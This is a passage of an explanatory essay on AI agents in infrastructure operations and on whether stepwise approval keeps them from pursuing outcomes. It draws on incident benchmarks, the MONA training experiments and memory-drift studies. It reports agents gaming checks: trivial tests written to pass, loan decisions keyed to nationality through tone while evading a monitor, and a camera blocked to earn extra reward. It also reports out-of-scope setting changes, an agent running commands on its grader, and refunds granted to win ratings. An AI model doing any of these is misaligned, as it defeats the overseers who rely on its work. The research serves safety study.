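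*Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a similar search for a rule to place virtual machines, the rented shares of a physical server that customers use as separate computers. The researchers compared candidate rules with BestFit, a traditional rule that picks the fullest server. They replayed records of requests from Huawei Cloud and counted how many virtual machines each rule placed before the cluster ran out of room. Each round of the search took about two minutes, and the whole search took 200 to 300 rounds, or 7 to 10 hours. That would be far too slow inside the loop, but the search can be run before the rule is put into use.

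Small gains are worth having at this scale because a rule that fits 1 percent more work onto 100,000 machines saves about 1,000 of them. The owner can test the rule on old records before installing it. If customers' requests later change, the owner needs to test the rule again and perhaps order a new one, as with a cooling controller.

### Following one incident

These rules stop working in incident response, where the cause of the failure is unknown and each test depends on the result of the last one. A team can still divide the work into a read-only diagnosis, a proposed fix, an approval and the application of the fix.

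Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes a simple case in which users of a demonstration web shop are getting errors. The agent reads the alerts to find out when the errors began, then uses logs and records of individual requests to narrow the failure to traffic to the front end. It checks a map of the services to see which programs are involved. In their configuration files, it finds a network policy (a rule about which programs may exchange traffic) that blocks the front end completely.

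The diagnosis was closed-loop work because the agent had to choose each step based on the previous one. But the agent changed nothing, so nobody had to approve each step. The test ends with the diagnosis, but in real operations the agent would then hand over the evidence, a command to remove the policy, a command to restore it and the error rate it expects after the removal. An engineer would check whether the policy was protecting anything, approve the change and watch the error rate fall, so an incident of this kind needs one approval.

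*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder case, in which a hotel booking application is set to time out each request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. Under a load of 3,000 requests a second, a brief shortage of processor time slows the replies, so every request times out and the application starts retrying. In the worst case, the services receive 31 attempts for each request, or 93,000 a second. The retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage has ended.

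A metastable failure continues after its original trigger is removed. An engineer might reduce retries, check whether the load falls, then turn away some traffic or restart services one at a time. The result of each change determines the next, so a team that approves every change separately has to stop several times while the application is down. In Clark and colleagues' tests, no agent identified both interacting causes of any metastable failure.

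### How much time approvals take

Many services have a monthly availability target. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9 percent target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime.

| Monthly target | Downtime allowed | Six-minute approvals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 432 minutes | 72 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 7 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | None |

A 99.9 percent availability target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Five approvals of six minutes each would use 30 of those minutes and leave 13.2 for everything else. In SREGym, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code took an average of 11.7 minutes to repair a failure without waiting for anyone. With the five approvals, a single incident would take 41.7 minutes, nearly the whole month's allowance.

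The calculation assumes the whole service is down. If the target counts failed requests and only a tenth of requests fail, 30 minutes of waiting uses up three minutes of the allowance. The quickest way to gain time may therefore be to limit the damage, for example by sending traffic to a second site, before looking for the cause at a normal pace.

Teams can also approve actions in advance. The best candidate is rollback, the return to an earlier version. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5 percent of the most serious incidents. In many such cases, the team already has a recent working version, and it can write and test the rollback before releasing anything new. The table suggests limits for this and other common actions.

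| Action | Reasonable limits for advance approval | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs, measurements and settings | No passwords or customer records | Access to private data |
| Restart a service | One copy at a time, at most three an hour | Restarting the only copy of a database |
| Add capacity | A maximum number of copies and a spending limit | Anything above the maximum |
| Roll back a release | The last version that ran normally, with no change in data format | Older versions, or any change to stored data |
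| Move traffic to another site | Enough spare capacity there | Moves that would overload the other site |
| Change a setting | Listed settings, within a tested range | Every other setting |
| Delete data or widen access | None | Every case |

An incident might then need one live approval instead of five, for new code that removes the underlying bug. If a rollback has already restored the service, that approval isn't urgent. The team has in effect approved a controller, because the limits determine which actions may follow from which observations.

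### What the benchmarks measure

Early benchmarks for AI operations agents date from 2025. AIOpsLab gives agents a live Kubernetes application, but divides each failure into four separate problems: noticing it, locating it, finding its cause and repairing it. Clark and colleagues object that in a real incident, earlier evidence and actions shape later decisions. In *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), agents resolved 11.4 percent of the reliability scenarios.

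Newer tests use stronger models and harder checks. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of models and agent software on realistic business applications. After the agent finishes, the checking code keeps traffic running for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. The table gives the best results from four 2026 benchmarks. These results can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differ so much.

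| Benchmark | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Name the causes of 59 incidents from saved records | 56.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair 90 live failures | 60.7% with both correct, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
| Incident-Arena | Repair 20 live failures within an hour each | 64.3%, GPT-6 Astra |
| SRE-Marathon | Handle about 60 overlapping failures in 90 minutes | 41.3 points out of 100, a specialized agent with Kimi K2.5 |

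Diagnosis is improving quickly. When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, the best score was 47 percent. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, the current leaderboard, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2 percent. A model gets zero if it misses any true cause, and half if it finds the single true cause but adds a wrong one. These scores aren't comparable with the 11.4 percent in the original ITBench, because those agents also had to repair live systems.

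A correct diagnosis can be a poor deliverable. Fu and colleagues cite Cloud-OpsBench, a test in which agents named the right cause 76 percent of the time but supplied a complete chain of evidence only 38 percent of the time. A reviewer who gets the right answer without the evidence must either trust it or repeat the investigation. Fu and colleagues also cite R2Act, a study in which 40 to 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair.

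### What an agent gains by seeing the result

SREGym's results allow a rough estimate of what an agent gains by acting and looking again. Claude Code diagnosed 72.6 percent of the failures correctly and repaired 83.6 percent of those. It also repaired 54.1 percent of the failures it had diagnosed wrongly. Its overall success rate was therefore

0.726 × 0.836 + 0.274 × 0.541 = 0.755,

and about a fifth of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. For Stratus, an agent designed for this work that can undo a change and try another, the share was 30 percent with the same model.

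Some of these repairs would still work if handed over in one shot. Clark and colleagues observed that agents often matched a symptom to a standard remedy without understanding the cause, and an engineer might have approved the same remedy. In other cases, the agent saw that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Stratus made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. At six minutes per approval, it would wait about 23 minutes after a wrong diagnosis and 11 after a correct one. A better diagnosis therefore saves approval time, as well as making the repair more likely to work.

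Incident-Arena shows that much work can remain after an agent applies the right fix. Agents took the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 of 2,967 attempts they carried out every action in the reference solution. Only 59 percent of those 1,638 attempts passed. In 340 of the failures, the service had not recovered when the checks ran, sometimes because a queue was still draining, but more often because the agent stopped without clearing damage the fault had caused, such as duplicated records. In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule. In 145 cases, it did so by moving a maintenance window to another unsafe time.

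A team that accepts a fix as a finished product has to arrange separately for a person or program to watch the service under normal traffic and clear any remaining damage.

Fu and colleagues also conclude that agents should leave a correct fix alone. Within the same task, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action had pass rates averaging 20 percentage points higher than those that took at least five minutes. But an agent may keep working because it can see that the service is still failing, so a long delay may be a sign of a difficult attempt rather than the cause of its failure. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 percent, while more than doubling the cost of an attempt.

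### Many failures at once

In most benchmarks the agent has only one incident to handle. Tian and colleagues instead start an agent every two minutes for an hour and a half and give it up to 110 seconds each time. About 60 faults arrive during the first hour, and on average around six are active at once. Each lasts between four and twelve minutes before the test software removes it. The agent gets only a stream of alerts and has to work out which belong together.

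No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults while they were active. The only one to reach 2.4 percent was a fixed set of rules with no AI, which came second overall with 33.5 points. The agents used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on a budget of less than $8 a run, so stronger models might do considerably better. Tian and colleagues also made the load heavier than in a normal hour of production. With only five faults in a run, one of the agents handled 16.7 percent of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

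One of the few successes left little time for approval. A faulty release reached the checkout service at minute 62. The agent identified it and rolled it back at minute 65, and the service was healthy by minute 70, two minutes before the fault would have ended anyway. A six-minute wait for approval would have delayed the rollback until minute 71. If the rollback had been approved in advance, the agent could still have made it at minute 65.

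Agents sometimes made matters worse. With Kimi K2.5, one method left 50 percent more traffic degraded than doing nothing would have. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method reduced the damage slightly. Each figure comes from one run per application, so part of the difference may be chance, but an owner can't assume that an agent's intervention will do no harm.

### Agents with write access

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that divides an incident in much the way described above. According to AWS, its DevOps Agent investigates measurements, code and recent releases, then writes a plan with steps to resolve the incident, check the result and reverse the change. Until August 2026, the agent could read systems but not change them. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), by an engineer who had tracked the agent's permissions,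 reports that it could first change systems on August 25.

AWS's DevOps agent can now make some changes if a person approves them. *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) grants permissions for these "operator-approved mutations". According to AWS, the agent also applies its own limits even if a customer gives it broader permissions, and AWS keeps a record of the agent's activity that nobody can alter.

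For repairs that need new code, AWS describes a longer chain. The DevOps Agent passes its plan to Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, which edits the code and submits the change for review. Once a developer approves the change, the normal release software installs it. Each handover is a document that somebody can check. The chain is probably too slow to restore a service that is down, but it suits the permanent repair afterwards.

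In one case involving Kiro, engineers skipped much of this review. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that changes made by Kiro triggered several outages of AWS services. The affected service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their bills. Engineers had let the tool make changes with minimal oversight, and one of them called the result "entirely foreseeable". One interruption, in December 2025, reportedly lasted about 13 hours, which is as much downtime as a 99.9 percent availability target allows in 18 months.

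This is a newspaper's account, relayed by a trade publication, and Amazon might divide the blame differently between the tool and its permissions. The two are hard for an owner to separate, and a careless engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage.

Permissions can prevent some of this damage without any waiting. In Incident-Arena, agents changed a setting outside the permitted list in 448 of 3,000 attempts, or about 15 percent. Where the records identify the setting, most of these changes affected a subsystem other than the faulty one, and the owner could have blocked them with narrower access. However, restrictions only work if agents can't bypass them. In an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent found a flaw that let it run its own commands on the machine that graded its work.

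### When a live approval is worth the wait

For changes within the agent's permissions, the owner can compare the cost of waiting with the harm that a reviewer prevents. Let p be the chance that a proposed change is harmful, H the extra downtime it would cause and r the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches. Let w be the wait and s the share of requests failing meanwhile. A live approval saves downtime on average if

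r·p·H > s·w.

Suppose that during a complete outage, the reviewer takes six minutes per change and catches half of the harmful ones. If one rollback in fifty goes wrong and adds 20 minutes of downtime, the review prevents 0.2 minutes of downtime on average but adds six, so the team should approve rollbacks in advance. For a type of change that could cause a 13-hour outage, the review is worthwhile if more than about one in 65 would cause one. If the harm is lost data that takes two days to restore, the threshold is one in 240.

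If no requests are failing, s is zero and waiting adds no downtime. Changes to declared states, Terraform plans, autoscaling limits and scheduling code can nearly always wait for a reviewer, so this work is easy to divide into one-shot deliverables. So is read-only diagnosis, provided the evidence comes with it. Dividing the work adds downtime mainly when an outage takes several changes to repair, each change depends on the result of the last, and some are too risky to approve in advance. A team can estimate how much of its work is like this by using its incident records to count the minutes its engineers spent waiting for approval after the first attempted fix had failed.

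## Checking whether the divided system still pursues an outcome

A team that approves every change to its infrastructure knows what each change does, but may not know their combined effect. For owners who divide a job only to save labor, this is a question of performance. Others divide it because they want a capable AI system to have an output-directed objective and leave the rest to people, rather than work toward a goal in the world. Karnofsky's tool seemed to meet this condition because it stops after displaying each result, but a long series of displays can be directed at an outcome in the world even if nobody changes the model.

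Suppose an AI adviser recommends a cooling-water temperature once a day. A script adds yesterday's energy reading to each prompt and asks for an improvement, so the adviser moves the temperature by 0.1 °C in whichever direction has been saving energy. An engineer who reviews each change separately approves them all, because a tenth of a degree is harmless. After a month the water may be 3 °C warmer, a total change the engineer might have refused. Nobody gave the adviser a goal for the month, but feeding back the energy reading and asking for an improvement every day had the same effect.

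### When results return to the prompt

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designer didn't want. It usually arises in training, when a developer adjusts a model to earn more reward. It can also arise after training, when a model receives scores for its earlier outputs and adjusts later ones to score higher. This is known as in-context reward hacking, and Pan and colleagues (2024) described two mechanisms for it. In output refinement, the model revises an output in response to feedback on earlier versions, as the adviser does with its water temperature. In policy refinement, the model changes its approach to the task. For example, if a safety limit blocks one of its recommendations, the adviser may search for a series of permitted settings with the same effect.

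Researchers have tested output refinement by having a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), agents in such a loop may make their posts more toxic without being asked to. *LCO* (2026) tests a remedy for both output refinement and policy refinement. With the remedy, engagement still rose from tweet to tweet, while toxicity showed no significant trend (p = 0.99 for GPT-4), though this doesn't rule out a small one. For policy refinement, *LCO* uses simulated tools where a wrong action could leak private data or lose money, and reports safer behavior with about the same helpfulness.

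An automatic evaluator can cause the same problem as a human audience. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model repeatedly revised essays in response to an evaluator's feedback. The evaluator's scores rose while human ratings fell, though the model received no training during the process. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases as feedback on their code. Even recent models showed considerable in-context reward hacking, and training on examples with faulty feedback only partly corrected it. An owner whose energy meter or simulator has an error could therefore receive advice that exploits the error.

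### What memory carries over

Starting a new conversation removes this feedback, unless the system stores it. Many agents keep a record of past actions and ratings, and software adds the relevant entries to the prompt when a similar task comes up.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested such a memory with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60 percent of the cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well before at the expense of the customer or the company. Without the memory, the models never did so. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

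The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the percentages don't measure how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. In a second experiment, they let the memory build up as the agent worked. An agent based on the older model Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. An agent can thus turn one successful exception into a general rule, so its owner can't rely on a short trial to reveal the problem.

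*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. It put models through three rounds of related questions and stored each answer in memory. In one version, a simulated user also gave poor ratings to safe answers that took time or effort and good ratings to risky shortcuts. By the third round, Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to 90 percent of questions with this feedback and 81 percent without it. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 89 and 81 percent. Every rate was high from the start because the memory already contained misleading entries, but the difference of eight or nine points can be attributed to the feedback. Real customers often rate service similarly, since they notice a delay immediately and may never learn about the risk it avoided.

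### Training one step at a time

An owner can erase a system's memory, but that doesn't undo the changes training makes to the model itself. If a developer trains each new version on the results of the last version's advice, the new model may start with whatever strategies raised the score, including ones nobody noticed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) warns that this loop can progressively reinforce loophole exploitation. Some of its 72 simulated settings are based on real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers later closed. The paper also finds that patches written by language models often close only the shallow loopholes.

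Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that avoids learning from later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + γ·V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, V the total reward expected from then on, and γ the discount factor. MONA replaces the second term and maximizes

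r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an action today makes a high score possible next week. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to take that action by trial and error, even if no person understands why it works. Under MONA, the action gets credit for next week only if the overseer expects it to help. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence its later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step.

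They compared the two methods in three test environments, with the same rewards for both in each.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

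The second environment used invented loan applications. The model summarized each application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher because it described English applicants' finances in a more negative tone than Welsh applicants' and used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never found any.

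To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver just one. But each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent that spends 30 extra steps blocking the camera and delivering a second box gains 0.7. With accurate approval scores, an agent that planned one step ahead delivered one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but the researchers could still find one that produced good work without cheating.

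### What the short horizon costs

MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't recognize as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. The AI at Yokkaichi also moved the valves in ways experienced operators had not thought of, and some of its savings may have depended on that.

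The adviser can still outperform the engineer who oversees it. If the engineer accurately predicts how well they would do by taking over after each possible action, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as the engineer, because it compares all the available actions at every step, while the engineer might miss the best one. Real engineers make prediction errors, so this result is a goal rather than a guarantee.

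An overseer who bases approval on observed or accurately simulated results can bring back the outcome scoring that MONA removes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The reward hacking returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. An engineer can use past experience to judge a recommendation, but shouldn't wait for the energy bill before rating it.

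In a pilot study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Heath (2026) tried to replace the overseer with learned software. In the published data for the camera game, Heath found that a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. With the best learned overseer, it also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9 percent of the time. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low figure may reflect too little training. A system that rarely does anything useful also has few chances to cheat, so zero cheating is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe.

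MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. A model can still flatter its overseer or write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for someone to evaluate accurately. In January 2025, they considered the method unnecessary for current systems. They tested it only in small, artificial settings. The experiments show how the horizon affects cheating, but not what an owner would lose by using MONA in a working plant.

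### Control in the surrounding software

Even a model trained one step at a time can become part of a system that pursues an outcome. Suppose a program generates 20 recommendations with the cooling adviser, simulates each and passes on the one with the largest predicted energy saving. It repeats this every hour with new readings. The adviser may have learned only to write sensible recommendations, but the program selects for energy savings. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal this.

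*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this division between a learned model and the engineered software around it, and calls the boundary a "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. The model produces text, while the software controls which tools the model may use, what it remembers, when it retries and when it stops. The paper argues that where to place control is a major design choice, and that small changes to the software can greatly change what the same model does.

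This arrangement helps an owner in one respect, because people can read a stopping rule or a list of permitted tools much more easily than they can find the equivalent in a neural network. The paper also warns that a system that only advises people can still influence events by shaping what they believe and which options they consider, especially if they stop checking its advice.

The paper predicts that control will move into the model over time. Developers increasingly train models on the results of whole sequences of tool use, so the model learns when to retry, what to remember and when to stop. The software around the model may look the same but control less. The paper doesn't measure how far this shift has gone.

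### Five checks on a cooling adviser

An owner can check for these routes by asking five questions. The table applies the questions to three versions of a cooling adviser that recommends a water temperature every hour. The versions differ in how the developer scores them and how the owner sets them up.

| Check | Version scored on forecast accuracy | Version scored on an engineer's approval | Version scored on energy saved over the following month |
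|---|---|---|---|
| What is each output scored on? | Error in its forecast of energy use at the recommended setting | Rating given before the change takes effect | Metered energy use compared with a baseline |
| Over what horizon? | One hour | One recommendation, plus the later effects that the engineer foresees | 30 days, or 720 recommendations |
| What memory persists? | Past readings | Notes that an engineer has checked | Past advice and the savings that followed |
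| Who chooses the next input? | A fixed schedule | The engineer | The program |
| Can an output change the data used to judge it? | Yes, by favoring settings with predictable results | Only by influencing the engineer | Yes, through both the plant and the baseline |

Scoring an adviser on forecast accuracy can reward it for wasting energy, although this looks like the safest score because it seems to concern only the quality of the output. Suppose one chiller uses 100 units of energy in an hour, with a typical forecast error of 8, while two chillers use 110, with a typical error of 3. The average squared error is 64 with one chiller and 9 with two. An adviser that chooses the setting therefore scores better by recommending two chillers, which use 10 percent more energy. The short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the incentive arises within one hour.

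The owner can choose the setting at random, within safe limits, in 5 percent of hours and score only the forecasts for those hours, which gives about 36 scored forecasts a month. This removes the adviser's incentive to improve its score by steering the plant toward a predictable setting.

The version scored on approval is closest to MONA. Its main weakness is its reliance on the engineer's judgment, because a persuasive explanation could earn a better rating than a good recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its actions can make this kind of reward hacking more likely. A bare number leaves much less room for persuasion, since a water temperature between 7 and 10 °C in half-degree steps has only seven possible values. Without an explanation, though, the engineer may reject a good but unusual setting, so the owner has to choose between better-informed approval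 and less opportunity for persuasion.

The version scored on monthly savings can find improvements that the others would miss. It might recommend taking a chiller out of service for cleaning, which reduces capacity today but saves energy for weeks. An engineer could also give credit for that recommendation, because the later benefit is well understood.

But the same horizon also leaves room to game the measurement. Suppose the plant normally uses 100 units of energy a week. The owner adds up the savings over four weeks, measuring each week against the one before and counting any increase as zero.

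| Strategy | Energy use by week | Savings credited | Energy actually saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient operation | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Alternating waste and thrift | 110, 90, 110, 90 | 40 | 0 |

The useless strategy gets four times the credit. An adviser scored on each week separately would gain nothing by wasting energy to raise the next week's baseline. The owner could also keep the monthly score but use a fixed baseline from before installation, adjusted for weather and computing load. This prevents the trick only if the owner anticipates it, and a capable adviser may find others.

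The horizon depends on both the discount factor γ and the time between recommendations. With γ = 0.99 and one recommendation an hour, a result a week away has 18 percent of the weight of an immediate one. With a recommendation every five minutes, it has practically none. The owner should therefore ask for the horizon in hours or days. Retraining doesn't necessarily lengthen the horizon. The Trane controllers learned from new data every day, but chose their settings by predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes.

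Two simple experiments can supplement the questions. In the first, the owner runs a second copy of the adviser, with an empty memory, on the same readings. If the two copies' advice gradually diverges, someone should find out which memories caused it and whether they are justified. In the second, which adapts the nationality test, the owner gives the adviser identical readings twice, changing only whether the current week will count toward the baseline. This shouldn't affect the advice, so a consistent difference suggests that the adviser has learned to exploit the measurement.

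The answers can change even when the model stays the same. If somebody adds last month's savings to the second version's memory and asks it to improve on them, that version gains most of the third version's features. The owner should therefore repeat the checks after changes to the prompt, memory or surrounding software, as well as after new training.

### Whether a short horizon will last

One view is that a short horizon and a narrow choice of actions leave little room for a harmful strategy. An adviser can't learn to sacrifice today's score for next month's if next month's score never affects its training. If it controls only a water temperature within safe limits, even a bad strategy can do only limited damage. The MONA experiments support the claim about short horizons, since shortening the horizon removed cheating that took several steps, with the rewards otherwise unchanged. An action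 that scores well now may still happen to set up a later trick, but a system is much less likely to reach a complicated strategy by accident than when training rewards it for finding one.

The opposing view is that competition will lengthen the horizon. Gwern's economic argument applies because buyers want lower energy bills rather than recommendations engineers like. A supplier that trains on monthly savings may get better results than one that trains on approval, and a buyer may not see the difference in risk. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts a similar drift unless people deliberately resist it. However, it attributes the drift to end-to-end learning replacing engineered control and offers no evidence about competition between suppliers.

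Competition can also restore outcome scoring without a change in training. Suppose an owner tries 20 advisers, all trained only on approval, and keeps the one with the largest measured saving. If the measured savings are normally distributed, the largest will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Some of that margin may come from better advice and some from habits that happen to exploit the baseline. This selection is much weaker than training, which can use thousands of scored recommendations, but it strengthens if suppliers copy the winner and the owner repeats the contest every year.

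The pressure to train on long-run results depends on how much a supplier would gain from it. In a cooling plant, a change in water temperature has nearly all its effect within hours, and engineers understand most of the slower effects, such as dirt in a heat exchanger, so a supplier would gain little by scoring the adviser over a month. In sales or advertising, customers' trust and habits can take years to change, and nobody can predict them well. Suppliers there have much more to gain from training on long-run results, and overseers are less able to recognize a harmful strategy in the individual outputs.
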